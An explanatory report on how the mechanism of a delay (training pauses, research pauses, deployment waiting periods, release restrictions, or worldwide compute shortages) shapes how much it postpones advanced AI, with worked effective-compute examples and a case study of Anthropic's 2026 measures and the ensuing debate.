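# How the mechanism of delay shapes what an extra year before advanced AI buys

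## What a year of delay is made of

Delaying advanced AI means making systems of a given capability arrive later than they otherwise would. A company can cause a delay by waiting, a government by restricting chips or research, and a group of governments by treaty. A chip shortage can also cause one without anyone intending it. The main reason people want a delay is safety, because learning to control very capable systems takes time. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that this remains true even if AI systems do most of the work. The idea also has support inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing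 AI development deliberately.

People usually state the benefit of measures that delay AI as a number of months or years. But a year of one kind of delay can hold AI back much less than a year of another, because AI progress has several inputs and most measures affect only some of them.

### The inputs

The most visible input is training compute, the computing power that goes into producing a model, as opposed to running it for users. Research compute is the computing power that goes into experiments and into AI systems that do AI research. Developers spend far more on exploration than on the final training run, the one that produces the model with a name. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For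 two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that nobody released. (These are shares of money. Experiments keep chips less busy than a big training run does, so the final runs' share of the actual calculations is probably higher.)

The experiments yield algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less computing power. "Algorithmic" is slightly misleading, since much of the gain comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every pairing of old and new recipes with old and new data sets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

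Software efficiency, the capability that a unit of computing power yields, measures the level that methods have reached at a given date. Nobody knows precisely how fast it rises. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44× over six years, or a little under 2× a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to shared algorithmic progress over the whole period it covers, while training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold.

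The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Epoch AI's guess includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a raw model to reason, write code and follow instructions. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the "Secret Sauce" analysis concentrates on models without step-by-step reasoning. The disagreement still affects how much delay to expect from a chip shortage. If training compute drives progress at the frontier, a shortage should hold AI back a great deal, but research should make up more of the loss if Epoch AI's figure is right.

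A year of research also includes labour. Researchers choose which experiments to run and write the code for them, and AI systems now do a growing part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and wrote that much of the evidence allowed more than one interpretation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that capability progress at Anthropic has already reached twice its fastest earlier pace, and that AI's own research work plausibly explains this.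 If that is right, Anthropic now makes about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one calendar year, and a one-year stop would delay about twice as much progress as it would have then.

It is still unclear whether extra labour can keep speeding up progress without extra chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the roughly twofold speed-up as evidence against the strongest claims that experiments are the bottleneck, but thinks a shortage of compute could still limit progress later.

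The supply of AI hardware also keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and that compute spending is rising about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI.

### Effective compute

Training compute and software efficiency combine into one quantity, effective compute, which serves as a proxy for capability. It is the sum over time of the computing power a developer spends on training, with each unit weighted by the software efficiency of its date:

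E = C₁S₁ + C₂S₂ + C₃S₃ + …

C₁ is the training compute of the first period and S₁ the software efficiency in that period, and so on.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that some earlier models of AI progress, including Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, simply multiply training compute by software efficiency. If training compute means all the compute a developer has ever used for training, a method discovered today raises the value of compute used three years ago. The developer's capability would then keep rising through a year in which it trained nothing. If each unit of compute is instead multiplied by the software efficiency at the time it was used, and the results are added up, capability stays flat until training resumes.

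To see how this affects a delay, suppose a developer uses 10 units of training compute every half-year. Its software efficiency starts at 1 and doubles every half-year, as research from one half-year pays off in the next. That is growth of 4× a year, which is within Epoch AI's range and below its best guess. The developer starts with 10 units of effective compute from earlier work. The next four half-years add 10, 20, 40 and 80 units, so the total is 20 after six months, 40 after twelve and 160 after twenty-four.

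Now suppose the developer stops all training for the first twelve months but continues its research as before. At month 12 it still has its original 10 units, but its methods are four times as good, so the next two half-years add 40 and 80 units. It has 130 units at month 24 and reaches 160 about five weeks later, so the twelve-month pause in training delays that capability by 1.1 months.

The effect of a twelve-month stop depends heavily on which input stops and how far off the capability was. The table gives the milestone delay for three versions of the stop. Milestone delay is how many months later a capability arrives than it would have without the stop.

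| When the capability was due | Only training stops | Only research stops | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 7.5 months | 0 months | 12 months |
| Month 12 | 4.5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Month 24 | 1.1 months | 10.5 months | 12 months |

Stopping training causes the longest delay for systems that were about to arrive and shorter delays for later ones. Stopping research has no effect for the first six months but a large effect by the end of the second year. The developer loses the full year at every capability level only if both stop.

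The example leaves out several things that would push the delay above 1.1 months. It assumes that research goes just as fast when nobody is training large models, whereas *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats investment in compute as a source of algorithmic progress. Some methods also yield large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for a design that saves 10% on a small training run and makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A developer that skips a year of training also misses a year of practice at it. And if the next model needs a new design and has to be trained from scratch, earlier training is of little use. However, a developer that is barred from training can use its idle chips for experiments,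 which speeds up its research and would shorten the delay.

### Four meanings of "a year"

The example also shows why it is risky to report a delay by the length of the stop. A company can announce a year without a training run, and an auditor can check it, but the capability may arrive a year later than it otherwise would have or only a few weeks later.

When a company delays a model's release by a year, the model already exists and the company's own staff may be using it, so only the public waits. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a lab that stops only deployment can still learn from training how to build more powerful models. Such a delay can protect people from misuse of the model in the meantime. It does little about a danger that arises inside the company, and it may leave the public less prepared, because people adapt to AI largely by encountering it.

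The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" in a way that is closer to a third sense, moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. Applied to a single company, a year of delay in this sense means that the leading developer reaches the capability a year later, however long the stop that caused the delay.

Delaying the leading developer by a year may do little or nothing to delay when a capability first exists. If the leader is two months ahead of its closest rival and loses a full year, the rival develops the capability two months after the leader would have, so the world gains only two months. That two-month delay is what matters to anyone worried about the capability existing at all.

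The two months in this example are the leader's lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its closest rival in capability. Catch-up is when rivals narrow a lead while the leader waits or slows. Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to more developers and users through publications, theft, or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Diffusion complicates the calculation, because a follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It is uncertain how easily methods spread between developers. Denain and Wu reason that a follower should need fewer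 experiments and so spend a larger share of its research budget on final training runs. MiniMax's spending fits this but Z.ai's does not, and they call the evidence inconclusive. The "Secret Sauce" analysis found that developers differed by up to 61× in the compute they needed to reach a given capability, which suggests that much of the know-how stays with the developer that produced it.

### Telling one kind of delay from another

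Five questions are worth putting to any proposed or actual delay:

- Which inputs stop, and which continue?
- Who slows down?
- At what level of capability does the extra time come?
- What piles up for later?
- What do safety researchers have to work with in the meantime?

Stopping the inputs is harder than it looks, because companies can move resources from one project to another. In August 2026 OpenAI put security restrictions on work with its Astra models, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, a large part of post-training) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Work on other models grew and offset about 85% of the fall, so total use hardly changed. A limit can also fail to cover an input. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed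 common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could respect a limit on loss alone and still make its models much more capable.

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by several together. A single actor with a lead can "burn" it, using the time to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and let others pass. Burning a lead can last only until the others catch up, whereas an actor that drops out can hold back for as long as it likes while the others keep going.

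The level of capability at which a delay happens matters because time is probably worth more near the end, when researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones and get help from them. The AI Futures Project uses milestones to mark these levels. Automated Coder is AI that fully automates software engineering, top-expert-dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and takeoff is the period between the two. The project expects that holding research compute to a constant share of a company's total would add time mostly at fairly low levels, which it thinks is the wrong place. It makes an exception where rivals can easily steal or distill a model, because staying longer at a low level at least gives them less to take.

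Some of the time gained by a delay may be lost to faster progress afterward. An overhang is unused capacity to raise capability quickly, such as chips or methods that pile up while their use is restricted. AI Impacts describes two extreme cases, one in which progress resumes at its old rate after a pause and one in which it jumps to where it would have been anyway, and expects the truth to lie between them. OpenAI may have had an overhang without any rule to cause it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of saved-up research and spare computing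 power came into use together. gw offers this as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to know it is true. If gw is right, a stall of about two years in one input was followed by a burst of faster progress.

Finally, safety researchers need something relevant to study and the means to study it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the AI Futures Project's team, argues that if a long slowdown had come before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, much of the safety work from those years would have been useless afterwards. It also says that five years with capable AI systems helping on safety could reduce the danger more than ten years stuck at a low level of capability. Safety researchers need computing power too. A worldwide chip shortage leaves less of it for all research, including safety, while a rule that restricts only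 capabilities research can leave safety teams with more than they had before.

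## One developer slows down: Anthropic in 2026

A delay by one company is the easiest kind to start because it needs nobody else's agreement. In 2026, several measures held back different things at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company put off training its next model, adopted a short wait before using new models in its own research, and kept a finished model from the general public. In June the US government also forced it to withdraw two models for 19 days.

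| Measure | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of the next model | Research and work on existing models |
| Waiting period | 14 days after each model that advances the frontier | Use of the new model in research to improve later ones | Training, and research with older models |
| Restriction of Claude Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | General release | Development, and use by Anthropic and selected partners |
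| Withdrawal on government orders | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Customers' access to two models | Development |

### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pretraining delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend and in keeping with human values. The security work is mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it needs to.

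Amodei announced a second step in the same essay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this pause lasts until Anthropic has better misuse classifiers, the programs that screen what people ask a model to do, and that it has already delayed some launches. Unlike the pretraining delay, which affects when the next model exists, the release pause keeps existing models from customers.

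Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his reasoning that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would halve a three-month lead. Investors don't seem to have minded. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and may have moved for other reasons.

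Some readers wondered whether Anthropic was giving up anything by pausing. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that someone inside would expose it. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and could notice a sham pause. Still, a developer between two big training runs can lose little by announcing a pause in pretraining, and outsiders need to know its original schedule to tell how much it has lost.

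### Why dangerous capabilities slip by only days

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six weeks delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The earlier example of a developer whose software efficiency doubles every half-year shows how six weeks can shrink so much. Suppose the developer loses its first 42 days of training and keeps up its research. It has to make up the lost training later, but by then it has better methods. For a capability that was due after six months, its methods are by then twice as efficient, so it needs 21 extra days. For one due after a year it needs 10.5 days, and for one due after two years, when its methods are 16 times as efficient, it needs 2.6 days. (The last figure lands close to the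 AI Futures Project's partly by luck, since the growth rate in the example is only illustrative.)

This also partly reconciles Lifland's estimate with Amodei's "very substantial". Amodei is comparing the delay with the gap between competitors, which depends on who has the better model in the next few months. In that time, a missed training run sets a company back by weeks. Lifland is asking about more distant capabilities, and Anthropic will have made up most of the lost time by the time they are due. So the delay hurts Anthropic's business more than it postpones dangerous AI.

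Anthropic may not need the new pretraining run to keep advancing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider what would happen if companies stopped improving their pretrained models but continued all their other work. They are unsure how far post-training depends on better pretraining. But they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches top human researchers, and that such an AI could then most likely build smarter ones. If so, delaying pretraining would leave open the route that matters most for the pace of AI research.

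There are two reasons to expect a somewhat longer delay than two or three days. First, developers learn things from a new pretrained model that they don't learn from small experiments, and Anthropic will now learn them six weeks later. Second, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams (inference is the running of finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work. Anthropic is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Lifland's estimate assumes that research continues during the pretraining delay, but losing these people should slow research too. The transfers could well outlast the six-week delay and set back Anthropic's capability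 progress more than the delay itself does.

Whatever the exact figure, the world as a whole gains that time only if Anthropic has the lead.

### Why fourteen days delay AI more

According to Constantin, Anthropic will keep each new model that advances the frontier out of research on later models for 14 days after training ends. Amodei calls this waiting period an experiment, which may be lengthened, and wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research and about four weeks for top-expert-dominating AI. That is several times the effect of the six-week pretraining delay, even though the waiting period looks like the smaller sacrifice.

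The two measures act on different parts of the research process. AI systems now do much of the work of making better AI, so a better model speeds up development of the next one. The waiting period slows this loop with every new model.

If each new model doubles a company's research speed, a company that waits 14 days to use one loses seven days, because the work it does with the older model during the wait would have taken seven days with the new one. Over four such models, the loss is four weeks. The pretraining delay, by contrast, happens only once, and better methods later make up for most of it. Even one such 14-day wait would lose the company more time than Lifland estimates for the whole six weeks.

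When improvements are smaller, each wait loses less time, but there are more waits. If every new model speeds up research by 10%, each wait loses about 1.3 days. Seven such models together nearly double the speed, and their waits lose about nine days in total.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same kind of calculation for a later milestone, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. They found that a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. They explain that the delay isn't longer because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the losses add up from model to model, a later milestone should be delayed longer. But Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. If that model overstates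 how much AI systems speed up research, both estimates are too high.

Much depends on Anthropic keeping the rule throughout takeoff. It has promised only an experiment, and the rule sets its research back furthest when keeping it matters most. Waiting two weeks to use a model that makes research 10% faster delays progress by a little over a day, but the same wait for a model that makes research ten times as fast delays it by nearly 13 days. A company that feels a rival close behind will be most tempted to drop the wait at that point.

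The company also has to decide which models count. An improved version of an existing model may not obviously advance the frontier, but a series of such versions could add up to a great deal of progress. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a way to close this gap. For each saved version, the developer would file a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights) with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

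The same proposal gives two reasons to block the use of a new model while letting training continue. If developers had to stop training during the tests, they would have an incentive to submit fewer versions for testing. They would also keep discovering better methods during the pause, which would build up an overhang. A waiting period creates an overhang too, as Larsen and colleagues point out, because the company holds a more capable model that it isn't yet using. But with a 14-day wait, the company is never more than two weeks behind what it could be using, so the overhang stays small.

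As Lotz reports it, the 14-day rule covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. If that wording is right, Anthropic's safety staff could work with each new model for two weeks before their colleagues use it to build the next one. Two weeks may be too short to find every problem. annawang would start at 10 days and possibly go up to 90, because some problems are hard to bring out in a short test, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a model works on one task for a long time.

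In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, compare this type of rule with a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on capabilities research. They think the cap would slow progress immediately, while a lag in using new models would bring its benefits over the longer term. They slightly favour the cap but say they may well change their minds, and would ideally have both. The lag's delayed effect makes sense, since it can't slow research much until AI does a large part of the work.

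### What six weeks can do for the weights

The case for the pretraining delay is stronger when judged by its stated purpose. Nobody can steal the model's weights before the model exists, and the delay gives Anthropic at least six more weeks to prepare the systems that will hold them, even if it sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The extra staff make those weeks more useful. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than 11 person-years of work, though some of that time will go to learning a new field, and not all of them are going to security. Constantin reports that Anthropic has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell from that number how much safer the systems are, because most of the issues could be minor and a skilled thief needs only one serious flaw that the company missed.

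Better security can also protect far more time than the delay creates. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If someone in China stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, that gap could disappear almost at once, at least for anyone with enough chips to run it. Anthropic and the US government would then have less room to slow down later without falling behind. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks the danger of theft is growing because American companies have made distillation much harder, which leaves Chinese developers with more to gain from stealing weights.

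Securing the weights doesn't protect the better methods that Anthropic's researchers continue to discover while the next training run waits. A method can leave the company in someone's head or in a short document. Larsen and colleagues warn that discovered but unused methods can leak and speed up other developers. The pretraining delay adds six weeks' worth of these unused methods.

### Holding back a finished model

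Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but chose not to release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to selected companies and organizations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

This delayed the spread of the capability rather than its arrival. How much protection that gave depends on how long the head start lasted and how many flaws people repaired during it.

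By November 2026, few repairs had been confirmed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

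An AI model can search code for flaws day and night, but the people responsible for the code still have to confirm each flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. A longer head start would help them get through the backlog of unfixed flaws, but using the same model to find more would mostly add to it.

The ledger may well miss much of the benefit, because a company can use a model to search its own products and repair what it finds without Anthropic listing the repair. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That is more than in any earlier full year, and Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Some of these repairs may not have involved Mythos Preview, because other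 strong models were available by then. The restriction therefore probably made well over 217 repairs possible, but these figures don't show how many more.

OpenAI followed about four months after the announcement, restricting Astra in August because of its possible hacking capabilities. The restrictions don't prove that Astra equalled Mythos Preview on any particular test, but they do show that a second company was by then treating its own models as a comparable danger. Attackers did not necessarily gain anything at that point, because OpenAI could restrict its models too.

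Attackers gain more when a similar model appears with weights that anyone can download, since no company can withdraw it or screen its users. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that such models trailed the best closed ones by that margin in cybersecurity. If the same gap applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent was due around October or November. The head start would then have been running out around when VulnCheck counted 4,866 reported flaws without a recorded fix.

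The government's intervention in June also delayed release, but Anthropic had not chosen it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. For those 19 days, customers could not use the models and nobody could misuse them through Anthropic's service, but development continued inside the company.

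A withdrawal like this could even speed up research for a while, because the company can put the many chips that served customers to other uses, much as OpenAI shifted computing power from Astra to other models in August. But lost sales leave less money for chips later. Nineteen days is too short for either effect to matter much. Both could matter more in a year-long ban on release that left research alone.

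### From a promise to pause to a judgment about the race

Anthropic once promised more than any of these measures. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be and set out the protections each level required. If its models advanced faster than its protections, Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones until the protections caught up. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

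Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would still delay development by itself, but only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If Anthropic were level with OpenAI or slightly behind, it could therefore find its own protections inadequate and continue development without breaking its policy.

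The company's main reason is that a pause by one careful developer may make things worse. The others would keep going, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer study the most advanced models or influence how others build them. Amodei makes a similar argument in November's essay. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. In the meantime, he wants the company to lead a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because recruits and customers ask for them.

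RogerDearnaley illustrates this reasoning with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance when a competitor does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But this assumes that Anthropic's racing doesn't change the odds. If Anthropic would have an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70% if it stays in the race and 60% if it drops out. If its presence makes everyone hurry enough to lower both original figures by more than 10 percentage points, the world would be better off without it in the race. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, since being ahead gives Anthropic more influence and also accelerates the field.

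Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the trade is a bad one. In his view, Anthropic draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example without being in the lead, which weakens the case for staying in front.

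Other critics have objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic reached it. Some of them find the policy defensible and never expected the company to pause under the old one except in unusual circumstances. But they think Anthropic should have acknowledged this much earlier and more clearly, and they now trust its judgment less. By November, opposition had become very public. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared it was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

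The November delay looks much like what the old policy required. Anthropic found that its protections fell short of what the next model needed, put off training, and said it would wait longer if January's progress wasn't good enough. But this time Anthropic acted by choice, and it will decide whether it has met the standard it set for itself.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a stronger version. One frontier company would announce that it had stopped all its frontier training runs, or both those runs and its small-scale capabilities research. It would move its staff to alignment and product work. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every other company. If the others didn't follow, it would resume. Irving concedes that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether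 its rivals were responding, something companies don't usually do.

A pause that also covered capabilities research would yield far more time than Anthropic's pretraining delay, because better methods couldn't then make up for the missed training. The plan to resume if nobody followed would limit how much of its lead Anthropic could lose.

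## A worldwide shortage of computing power

A worldwide shortage of computing power slows every developer without anyone having to negotiate or check compliance, whereas a company that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up. Export controls create a shortage in only one country, so developers elsewhere carry on. A shortage limits research as well as training. Anthropic can make up for most of its six weeks without pretraining because its researchers keep finding better methods, but a developer without enough chips finds fewer of them.

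### Why supply might not keep up

In 2025 Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that AI companies' computing power would soon grow more slowly because bigger projects have longer lead times. The lead time is the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model.

| What the developer needs | Spending on computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
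| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Over the whole range, the lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. This is a loose estimate. Elsewhere, the same article gives the growth in lead time as 8 months, with 4 months as a plausible alternative.

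Long lead times slow growth because investors don't want to commit everything at once. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A project a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows whether investors would get their money back. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see how much revenue the resulting models bring in, and only then decide on the next one. Each round lasts at least as long as the lead time, so the rounds get longer as the projects grow.

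OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold each year. At that pace, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that growing lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Other things data centres need can run short too. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. The price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Permits can also add years. Federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to matter less in the current political climate. Local opposition can block permits, but a data centre turned away by one town usually gets built somewhere else, so opposition would have to be widespread to reduce the world's supply of computing power.

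Builders can sometimes finish much faster than this. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years. A government that treated AI as a national emergency could probably shorten other waits, though spending more can't do much to speed up a chip plant that takes four years to build.

By late 2026, the slowdown hadn't clearly arrived. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales of AI computing power were still growing by about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI puts the figure for 2023 at roughly 6×, but that was during the surge after ChatGPT's release. Signs of further slowing since 2024 aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips show up in the data. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single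 site has doubled every 10 months. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that its customers were still asking for more.

The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown faster than sales. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the stock's growth at 3.3× a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, and the stock can't keep growing faster than the sales that add to it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the stock's growth over a more recent year at 2.6×.

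### Who runs short first

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). If the supply of chips grows 2.5× a year, a developer can sustain 5× growth only by doubling its share of the world's chips every year or by moving chips from other uses to training.

During a shortage, the biggest AI companies could keep increasing their training compute for a while by taking a larger share of the world's supply and by moving more of their own chips to final training runs. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the leading labs use a minority of the world's AI computing power. The rest runs systems such as recommenders, image generators and biology models. A company with a tenth of the world's supply could double its share a little over three times before it had everything. Within a company, final training runs use a small part of the research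 budget. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that shifting more chips to them could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one to two years, even while growth in total computing power slowed.

A worldwide shortage would not slow everyone equally, because OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid a university or a small developer. If they do, a mild shortage might delay the leading companies very little while making it much harder for others to follow. That could extend their lead and make a later pause safer for them.

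Demand can cause a shortage even while supply grows quickly. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, companies have to choose between serving customers and doing research. Serving customers brings in the money for next year's chips, so companies may sometimes choose it over research.

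A shortage slows some kinds of work less than others. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for computing power itself. The supply of AI systems that write code and plan experiments is therefore growing faster than the supply of chips to run the experiments. How much this helps a developer during a shortage depends on whether research needs workers more than experiments, and forecasters disagree about that.

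### Task length in proportion to computing power

Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast that assumes experiments are what matters. They start from METR's measure of task length, also called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's computing power for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

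In their model, task length depends on effective compute, which they treat simply as training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency follows a growth law that economists often use for the production of ideas:

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ Sᵇ

S is software efficiency, and b measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of S halves the rate of further progress for the same research effort. Effort therefore has to keep rising to maintain a steady rate of progress, and if effort rises more slowly, progress eventually slows in proportion.

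Whitfill and colleagues assume that research effort depends only on computing power for experiments. Suppose the growth of all computing power halves, say from 4× a year to 2×, so that it takes two years to get the increase that used to take one. Training compute and research effort then grow half as fast, and software efficiency soon does too, because it depends on research effort. Effective compute is training compute times software efficiency, so its growth also halves. If each doubling of effective compute multiplies task length by the same factor, task length also grows half as fast.

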